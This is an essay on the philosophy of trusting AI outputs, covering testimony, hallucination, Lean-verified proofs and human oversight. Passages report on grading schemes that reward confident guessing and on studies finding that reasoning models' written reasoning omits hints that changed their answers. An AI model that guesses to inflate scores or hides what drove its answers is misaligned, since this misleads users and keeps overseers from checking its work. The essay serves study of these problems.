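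*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) borrows a distinction between informants, who convey information, and mere sources, from which people can learn something. A friend who tells you it's raining is an informant, and her dripping coat is a mere source. The paper argues that most people in ordinary conversation treat a chatbot as an informant. It points out that people argue with chatbots, get frustrated when one evades a question, and cite its answers in discussions, while companies build chatbots to apologise and correct themselves. Researchers and other experienced users may instead treat a chatbot as a mere source and check whatever it outputs.

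*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model's answers are not testimony. On its account, a model trained on text inherits the products of human testimony, but it lacks the standing of a witness because no speaker takes responsibility for its answers. The paper also discusses the philosopher Quentin Ruyant's proposal that chatbot outputs are props in a game of make-believe. If so, an answer can be correct within the game but false about the world.

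It seems right that the chatbot vouches for nothing. A company could vouch for its chatbot's answers, as a publisher does for an encyclopedia, but companies usually tell users to check the answers. Make-believe poorly describes what the writer is doing, though, because she isn't pretending that the bridge opened in 1932. The lack of a speaker also doesn't settle whether she should believe the answer, since people can reasonably believe a thermometer, which vouches for nothing either. She does lose one reason for belief, which is that the librarian would be embarrassed to get it wrong and so has a motive to be careful.

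### Relying on people who know more

Hardwig (1985) explained in *Epistemic Dependence* how people can reasonably believe things for which they have no evidence of their own. Suppose a cancer researcher tells a patient that laetrile doesn't cure cancer. The patient has good reasons to believe that the researcher has good reasons to believe it. According to Hardwig, her reasons are not evidence about laetrile, since the case against the drug gets no stronger when she hears about it. He admits that some philosophers would call them evidence, but says that most of his argument requires only that her reasons depend on the researcher's. There may be several people between the patient and the studies, but the chain has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

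Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team got a given number in it. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 events to find 47 that involved short-lived particles called charmed particles. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know such a result without having the evidence for it, or only the community as a whole knows it.

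He also thinks that a layperson who insists on making up her own mind about an expert matter will usually do worse than one who defers to an expert. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if she has grounds to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues.

A chatbot's answer can be part of such a chain. People saw the bridge open, newspapers printed the date, others copied it, and the model's training text contained it many times. But the model may not preserve the chain. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than it preserves who said something, where they said it, and what counts against it. An answer that goes back to a witness can then look just like one that doesn't. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of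 Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different plausible title, year and university, and none got the title or year right.

Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that opaque systems also create a problem for the accepted account of trust among scientists. An author of the physics paper who doubted a number could at least ask the colleague who produced it how they got it. But if the colleague got the number from an opaque program, they may not know how it was produced.

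### Can an AI system be an authority?

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that some AI systems already qualify as authorities because they are reliable and better placed than their users to find the truth. He then asks whether to accept what he calls AI preemptionism, the view that a user should let such a system's output replace her own reasons altogether.

The main argument for deferring to an automated system is based on track records. Suppose a system classifies 95 of 100 scans correctly, a doctor classifies 80 correctly, and they never misclassify the same scan. They disagree about 25 scans, and the system is right about 20 of those. If the doctor always defers, she makes 5 errors. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she can expect to make 12 or 13.

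But suppose that in three of the system's five errors she has information that the system lacks, such as that the patient once had an operation that left a scar. If she overrules the system only in those three cases, two errors remain. But if she also overrules it in more than three of the 20 cases where it is right, she makes more errors than if she had always deferred to it.

Lange rejects preemptionism partly for this reason and partly because opaque systems give no sign of uncertainty when they are wrong. He thinks a user should add the output to her other evidence. In his view, she should defer to the system unless the question lies outside the area in which people have validated it, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer, or she has evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account. In practice this is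 closer to preemptionism than it sounds, since a user who finds none of these conditions follows the system.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that accurate predictions don't make a system an expert, because expertise requires a relation to understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. It seems obvious to Lange, by contrast, that AI systems already serve as authorities, and he takes this as a reason to reject accounts on which an authority must have beliefs. His argument assumes much of what the other side disputes. The doctor needs to know how well the system does on scans like the one in front of her, so she doesn't have to settle whether to call it an authority.

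Chatbots are weaker candidates for deference than scan readers, because a scan reader does one task and people can test it on that task. A chatbot will answer questions about bridges, tax law and fungal infections, and its developers can't have tested it on everything. By Lange's first condition, the writer often shouldn't defer to a chatbot until she finds out how well it answers her kind of question.

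### Does a speaker's word need support?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses what reason a hearer has to believe a speaker she knows nothing about, given that speakers can lie, make mistakes or express themselves badly. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, think she needs support from elsewhere, such as her experience that strangers usually give correct directions. Anti-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, think she may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason for doubt, much as she believes what she sees. One argument for this view is that small children have to believe a great deal before they can check any of it.

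Reductionists and anti-reductionists may end up giving similar advice about chatbots. The anti-reductionist's default of believing what people say is plausible partly because speakers usually say what they believe and risk blame if it is false. If a chatbot has no beliefs and risks nothing, the default needs another basis. The obvious one is that the chatbot's answers are usually right, and reductionists already require evidence of that.

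People also need to recognise a good source. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) uses the philosopher Edward Craig's idea that a good informant is competent and gives some sign of it that an inquirer can detect. A librarian's job is such a sign, but the most noticeable sign a chatbot gives is how well it writes.

### Fluency

In people, fluency is a fair sign of knowledge. Suppose the librarian is right 80 percent of the time. She answers without hesitating in 90 percent of the cases where she is right and 30 percent of those where she is wrong. When she doesn't hesitate, the probability that she is right is

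0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.92.

Suppose a chatbot is also right 80 percent of the time, but its answers are equally smooth whether they are right or wrong. The probability that a smooth answer is right is then still 80 percent, though the writer may feel as sure as she would with the librarian. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, cite a mock-trial study in which jurors found more confident witnesses more credible, and they think the same habit misleads people about language models.

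Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that someone feels she knows a thing without having judged it. A search engine gives her a list of documents to compare, whereas a chatbot gives her one finished answer that hides how much its sources differed. The researchers argue that this harm would persist even if every answer were accurate.

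This last claim is hard to accept as it stands. Hardwig's patient has not evaluated anything either, nor has someone who reads a departure time off a railway timetable. If a chatbot were right about the capitals of countries 99 percent of the time, a process reliabilist would count a belief based on its answer as justified, however the model produced the text. In a related dispute, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for the truth. Like the reliabilist, Wyatt proposes in *Output first* to judge language models by the quality of their outputs instead.

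Quattrociocchi and colleagues also overstate their case when they say that models have no internal signals of uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answers were correct. But "Epistemia" describes a real loss. A reader who sees one smooth answer can't tell that historians disagree, and she loses the warning that a hesitant librarian would have given her.

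### Coherent explanations

The writer could ask the chatbot to explain its answer. A good explanation from a person usually suggests that she understands the subject, but Chacón Sartori's *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) found that this inference can fail with language models in two opposite ways. He tested mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round the model received measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was wrong, chose a change, and then received the result.

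In one task, the model tried to speed up ten small programs by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that turns a program into machine code. It received only rough measurements of the processor's activity. In the other task, it tried to improve the training of a small image-recognition network by choosing among 24 changes to the settings, and it received direct information about how the training was going.

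| Task | Changes that helped | Hypotheses that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Improving a network's training | 60% | 90% |

For one program, the model proposed a change that was supposed to reduce cache misses, which happen when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program got about 1 percent faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. In the other task, the model correctly identified that a new training method had made the network unstable, but its fix made the results worse.

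The evidence has weaknesses, several of which Chacón Sartori states. He did not measure whether the explanations were coherent, but assumed they were because he had required a structured format. He counted a hypothesis as correct if the predicted measurement changed, which could happen by coincidence. The tasks also differed in ways other than how much the model could see. In a separate test of how much past feedback to show the model, its average success rate on the programs peaked at 33 percent, so the 72 percent may depend heavily on the set-up.

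Still, two tasks are enough to show that the model can give a sensible explanation for a bad recommendation and a wrong explanation for a good one. A user should therefore judge its advice by how often it works. The advice can still be useful, since most of the model's changes helped in both tasks.

### Why models state falsehoods confidently

When a language model produces a plausible falsehood, researchers call it a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, explain why hallucinations arise and why they persist.

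The first step concerns pretraining. Suppose a program must sort true statements from random false ones, mixed half and half. It can use any language model to do this, by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it sorts statements wrongly. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can only guess which dates are false, so it will sort about half of the statements about that birthday wrongly. Doubling that rate gives an error rate of about 1, so if the model names a date, it will almost certainly be wrong. This agrees with the odds of a blind guess, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

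The result also suggests that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Post-training could teach a model to avoid such errors by answering "I don't know". It often doesn't, because most of the standard tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined worked this way. On these tests, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that admits what it doesn't know. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that post-training can make this worse, because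 the people whose preferences shape the rewards often like confident answers better than hedged ones.

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target in each test question and penalise errors to match. If the target is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. For a target of 90 percent the penalty is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 points. (For 75 percent the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) With probability p of being right, the average score for answering is

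p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9,

which is above zero only if p is above 0.9.

| Chance of being right | Average score, right-or-wrong grading | Average score, 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | −4 |
| 80% | 0.8 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |

OpenAI illustrated the problem in a post about the paper, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard. Its model o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined the rest. The first model is slightly better under right-or-wrong grading. With a 9-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would have scored −651 on 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −212. That comparison is a little unfair because neither model had been told about a penalty, but someone looking up facts would clearly be better off with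 the second. In November 2025 the company Artificial Analysis introduced a test, AA-Omniscience, that takes off one point for a wrong answer, which amounts to a 50 percent target. Only three of the models it first tested scored above zero.

Kalai and colleagues derive their account of pretraining mathematically. Their account of post-training is a convincing argument about incentives, but they do not test whether models hallucinate less after developers change the grading. Changing the grading also works only if a model can tell how likely it is to be right. If a model is 95 percent confident in a group of answers but only 70 percent of them are right, it will keep answering and lose an average of 2 points per question. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be correct.

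### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which can improve the answer. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

A user can read a model's written reasoning as an argument and check each step herself. It then doesn't matter whether the steps describe what happened inside the network, just as a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the mathematician thought of the theorem. But if she also wants to read the reasoning as a report of what led to the answer, it has to be faithful to that process.

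In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had very probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign that the reasoning was complete.

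These models are now old, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. A model working through a long calculation may depend more on what it writes. But newer models are not necessarily easier to follow. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less informative for people reading it to check what the model is doing.

Chatbots' statements about themselves raise a related problem. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the origins of models' statements about their own "minds". The stock denial of having a mind was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers used afterwards. She argues that such a statement is evidence only if it refers to the state it seems to report and that state caused it. The answer "1932" may well pass a similar test, because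 the opening of the bridge led people to write down the date and the model learned from what they wrote. But if the chatbot adds "I have double-checked this", the phrase may come from the example dialogues, whether or not the system checked anything.

### What a user can check

The writer's best option is to ask for a source and read it. If the page exists, supports the date and comes from someone in a position to know, such as the state archives, she has restored Hardwig's chain and no longer depends on the chatbot. She needs to read the page, not just see a link, even when the model can search. Access to a search engine reduces hallucinations, as Kalai and colleagues note, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards the model for guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

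She can also look for agreement between independent sources. Suppose two sources are each right about 80 percent of dates, and when wrong, each picks one of ten plausible years at random. They will agree on the right year 64 percent of the time and on the same wrong year only 0.4 percent of the time, so if they agree, they are almost certainly right. But if one copied the other, the probability that they are right stays at 80 percent. Two chatbots that learned from much the same text fall between these two cases, and so does a website whose author got the date from a chatbot.

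An easy check is to ask the same question several times in separate conversations. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. If the answers vary, the user should not rely on any of them. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that the model is right, because a model that has learned a popular mistake may repeat it every time.

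Finally, she can test the chatbot on questions of the same kind. If she has many dates to fill in, she could first try it on 30 that she can look up and that are like the ones she needs. By the rule for runs without failures, 30 right answers in a row would support an error rate of at most about 10 percent for dates of that kind. The similarity matters because a chatbot that gives the right opening year for every famous bridge in Australia may still give a wrong one for a footbridge in a country town, which few people ever wrote about.

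## Can a result be known when no one understands how it was reached?

A fisherman with a tide table can know that high tide comes at 4.12 this afternoon without knowing why. Someone who understands the tides can also say what would happen if the moon were further away. Philosophers disagree about how to define understanding, but they mostly agree that it involves grasping how facts depend on one another, and that people know many things they don't understand.

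When an opaque system produces a result, people may fail to understand how the system reached it, why it is true, or both. A student using a pocket calculator may not know how the chip multiplies but still understand why twelve rows of twelve chairs make 144 chairs. A statistician may follow every step of a formula that predicts people's wages from their height without knowing why taller people earn more.

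### Protein shapes without an explanation

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, but finding it by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. The second version, from 2020, learned from known structures, and it also uses the sequences of related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are often close to each other in the folded shape. Nobody can fully follow how the network combines such clues.

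The best early evidence for AlphaFold's predictions came from CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and give the competing teams only the sequences, so no team can adjust its program to fit the answers. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. In 2020 AlphaFold's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms.

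A biologist also needs to know how far to trust the prediction for her own protein. AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the predicted structure around it would match an experiment. A score above 90 is very high, while one below 50 often means that this part of the chain has no fixed shape. The scores are useful because people have compared them with experiments. In 2024 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues checked predictions against X-ray data and found that many matched remarkably well, but some parts with very high scores were wrong. They recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses". A biologist who wants to design a drug to fit one pocket of the protein should confirm the shape of that pocket, whereas someone choosing which protein to study next can probably rely on the prediction.

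None of this explains how the chain folds. In 2022, Carlos Outeiral and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold and seven other programs reach a protein's final shape through stages like those of real folding. The programs predicted the type of folding pathway less well than a trivial rule based on facts such as the chain's length. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, but it too predicts structures, not how they form.

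### Link uncertainty

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding is usually a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon that people want to understand, rather than the network's opacity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

One of her examples is a completely transparent model. Around 1970 the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a board and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Even when the rule required only a modest share of similar neighbours, the board soon split into separate areas. The model shows how segregation could arise, but explaining why a real city is segregated also requires evidence that its residents moved because they had too few neighbours like themselves, and not, say, because landlords turned some of them away.

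By contrast, Sullivan thinks the melanoma network can help people understand the disease, even though it is opaque, because the link between moles and cancer is so well supported. She adds that people can often ignore the details of how a program works. For example, someone who knows that a program multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to n doesn't need to know the order in which it does so.

AlphaFold fits her view well. Much evidence links its output to the shapes of real proteins, but very little links its internal steps to how proteins fold. Understanding those steps better wouldn't supply the missing evidence because, as Oh and Jin argue, a faithful explanation of a model describes only the model.

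Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in 2022 that Sullivan's claim depends on what "understanding" means. If it means only a rough grasp of a subject, she is right, but her claim is weak. If it means being able to explain why something happens, they think that people's poor understanding of the network does hinder it. This seems right for at least some purposes. A doctor who hopes to learn a new warning sign from the melanoma network has to find out which sign the network uses, however strong the link between moles and cancer. She also needs evidence that the sign is linked to cancer, since it might be a quirk of the photos.

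Astronomers face both problems when they make images of black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, but it samples the incoming signal so sparsely that many very different images fit the data. An algorithm has to add assumptions, for instance about how smooth the image is. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers could use opaque machine learning for this step as long as other methods provide independent checks, and that they would then have little need to explain the network. Doboszewski and Elder worry more about simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, because physicists don't fully understand why these simulations succeed in some respects and fail in others. A network trained on them would have the same problem, even if someone could inspect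 all its weights.

### A proof too long to read

Mathematicians normally establish a theorem with a proof that others can read, so mathematics seems less likely to produce results that nobody understands. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken produced the first famous exception in 1976, when they used about 1,200 hours of computer time to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour.

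They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of these. They drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. The computer then checked every arrangement to confirm that if a map containing it needed five colours, some smaller map would too. This contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colours. Nobody could do all the computer's checks by hand.

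The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can read it from beginning to end and see that it works. Here she has to accept a report that a computer ran a program and got a certain result, which is more like the report of an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that people who accept the theorem know it partly from experience, which philosophers had thought impossible for a mathematical theorem. He imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius called Simon that they begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought that appealing to a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon's unexplained pronouncements.

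Tyler Burge replied in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that a mathematician working through a long proof relies on her memory and eyesight for access to the argument, but not as part of her justification. She doesn't add "my memory is reliable" to the proof as a premise. Burge thinks much the same can hold when she relies on other people and on computers. He extends the anti-reductionist view of testimony to computers built to do mathematics, which means she is entitled to accept their results unless she has reason to doubt them. So she can know a theorem a priori, meaning that her justification doesn't rest on observation, even though she could not have learned it without a machine.

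Burge shows that relying on a machine need not turn a theorem into an experimental finding. But the entitlement he describes lasts only while there is no reason for doubt, and programs often contain bugs. Once a mathematician suspects one, she needs evidence about the program, as Tymoczko said. Surveyable proofs aren't always safer, though. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem that mathematicians could check by hand, and Percy Heawood didn't find the mistake in it until 1890.

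### What a proof assistant checks

In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a new version of the proof in Coq, a proof assistant. Proof assistants are software for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. Lean, which OpenAI used in 2026, is another proof assistant.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first defines an even number as twice some whole number. If a = 2k and b = 2m, then a + b = 2k + 2m, which equals 2(k + m) by the distributive law, so a + b is even. A mathematician working on paper wouldn't bother to name the law, but in Lean she has to supply it or run an automated tool that does. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by Lean's rules.

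The kernel rejects a wrong step wherever it comes from, including from an AI model. A reader can therefore believe that the conclusion follows without trusting the model or following a thousand-page argument. She does need to trust the kernel, but it is short enough for experts to inspect, and she can run the proof through a second checker written by other people. She still depends on a computer, so Tymoczko could say that some of her evidence is empirical. But a hidden error would now have to get past a program that thousands of other proofs have tested.

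People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, since these can't be negative, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Someone who forgets this may prove a different theorem from the one she intended. A worse mistake is to write a definition that nothing can satisfy. Lean will then accept a proof of any claim about all things that fit the definition, because there are no counterexamples. Readers should also check that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, which Lean can list.

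Lean's public leaderboard for formal proofs divides the work this way, with people carefully reviewing each new problem and software verifying the solutions. Writing the statements can itself be hard. In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025), a contributor who was formalising the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions each worth a million dollars, said the project needed more specialists to help with the definitions.

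Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in a document of 249 pages (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, asks for a proof of any one of four statements, and Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* gives versions of them in Lean. Under statements A and B, a smooth flow always stays smooth, while under C and D it can break down.

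OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof of statements C and D. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found it about 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes longer and thinner. Its speed grows without limit in a finite time, though its energy stays finite.

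The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check because the company published the Lean files. Mathematicians also have to compare the formal statement with the official one, which requires the force to be smooth and to fade quickly at great distances. A version that left out either condition would be easier to prove and might not settle the problem. Statement A is about a fluid with no outside force, so a proof of C leaves open whether such a fluid can break down.

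Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the day that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result, which still faced further scrutiny. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported that in October the Clay Institute described the problem as "apparently" solved and said people still had to examine the proof. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

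This case is better for human understanding than the four-colour proof was. Nobody can follow the 2.7 million messages the agents exchanged, but mathematicians can study the write-up and learn why the vortex behaves as it does.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 don't.

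The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

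OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs might contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which would help readers judge the apparent successes. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems. If the model solved 350 of them and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for just 1 percent of the other 3,650, about 37 of its 387 apparent solutions would be wrong, or nearly one in ten. Someone reading an unchecked manuscript could not easily tell whether it was one of the 37.

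Reading them all carefully would take a long time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own area, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Some papers are also very badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If that paper has a correct Lean proof, he can know the result is true without understanding why.

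OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about the release. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group does not vouch for the proofs and thinks mathematics still needs human understanding, collective checking and people who take responsibility for what they publish. For now, it is reasonable to believe the results with Lean proofs once specialists have confirmed the formal statements, and to treat the rest as promising claims.

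### Who can answer for the tool?

Koskinen also thinks science depends on people who take responsibility. On what she calls the necessary trust view, scientists who rely on one another's work, like Hardwig's physicists, must be able to trust one another to be honest and careful. Nobody can trust a microscope in this way, but a biologist who doesn't understand how hers works can trust the engineers who do, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts its builders.

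According to Koskinen, this arrangement fails for AI systems that no one can fully understand, because nobody knows enough to take full responsibility for them. She describes a small, colourful patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to fool image classifiers. When the patch is in a photo, a classifier will label the photo "toaster" regardless of what else is there, and it isn't entirely clear why. Developers can work on this weakness now that they know about it, but none could have promised beforehand that it didn't exist.

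In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) replies that many of the systems scientists use are transparent, and that an opaque system does no harm if it only suggests ideas for them to test. His main objection is that Koskinen sets too high a standard for responsibility. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, although they don't fully understand what goes on in his brain. Scientists don't fully understand their own thinking either, so by Koskinen's standard none of them could be responsible for their own conclusions. Peters proposes that people can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He also warns that Koskinen's standard would give AI companies an excuse when their products fail.

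Peters is right that responsibility doesn't require full understanding, but his example of the child doesn't fully support his argument. A mother can take responsibility for a broken window by paying for it, even if she can't vouch for her son's account of how it broke. Scientists need colleagues who can vouch for results, and that requires a good way to check them.

OpenAI's mathematics illustrates the difference. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the staff state that their model generated the arguments, and that they themselves "take responsibility for their correctness". They could reasonably do so because they had formalised the proofs in Lean. In October the company gave no such assurance about the results it had not formalised. Koskinen's problem is most serious where scientists have no independent check at all, as when a network sorts millions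 of images that nobody will look at again. (Responsibility for harm outside science raises further questions.)

### Teaching people what a machine has learned

If a system has found something people don't know, perhaps it can help teach them. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

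The researchers looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that appeared when it chose one plan over another. They kept a pattern, which they called a concept, only if it seemed new compared with human games and they could teach it to a weaker version of the network. They tested this by training the weaker network on example positions and checking whether it then did better on new positions involving the same concept.

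Four leading grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and finally solved new puzzles. All four did better on the last set than on the first, though by very different margins. Their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas behind the moves, according to 72news.ru's summary of an extract from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*.

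The evidence is limited, since four players solved a few dozen puzzles each and there was no comparison group. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from easier puzzles at the end. Also, an answer counted as right only if it matched the move AlphaZero would play. That standard is sensible in chess, because the rules decide who has won and AlphaZero's record shows that its moves are good. A biologist studying a network that predicts disease has no such record for the network's internal concepts, even if its predictions are accurate. She could therefore learn to imitate the network without learning anything true about the disease.

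Kim accepts that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science. A grandmaster can win with an idea she can't put into words, but a scientist is unlikely to be satisfied with a method she can't explain to her colleagues. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He finds this unacceptable because the aim of physics is to understand everything from first principles. He hopes for tools that would break such solutions into pieces small enough for people to follow, and thinks neural networks might themselves do this.

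## Can a human overseer tell when the system is wrong?

When an AI model writes a proof in Lean, a small program can check every step. A bank or a hospital has no such program for its credit scores and alerts, so it usually relies on an overseer, a person who looks at the outputs and can override them. Human oversight, which lawmakers and companies often propose as the remedy for opaque systems, reduces errors only if overseers can tell wrong outputs from right ones.

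### What control requires

Suppose the ward's system recommends sending a patient home. A doctor controls this decision only if she can tell when to doubt the recommendation, for instance because she knows the system does badly with kidney patients. She also needs time to examine the patient, a way to stop the discharge, and enough authority to use it without being punished. If she has 20 seconds per patient, or has to defend every override before a committee, she will probably approve nearly everything, however much she knows. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) add in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer also has to want to do the job properly.

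In 2018, the debate about autonomous weapons led Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven to propose two conditions for "meaningful human control" that also apply to other systems. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

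A car's airbag meets both conditions fairly well, although nobody approves each inflation. It inflates in a crash, as the driver would want, and engineers understand it and are responsible for it. A clerk who clicks "approve" under every credit score may give the bank no control if the model relies on postcodes that the bank meant to ignore and nobody there understands how it works. So on this account, having a person approve each decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. This seems right, but the tracking condition is hard to check with a learned model, because someone has to find out which facts the output depends on.

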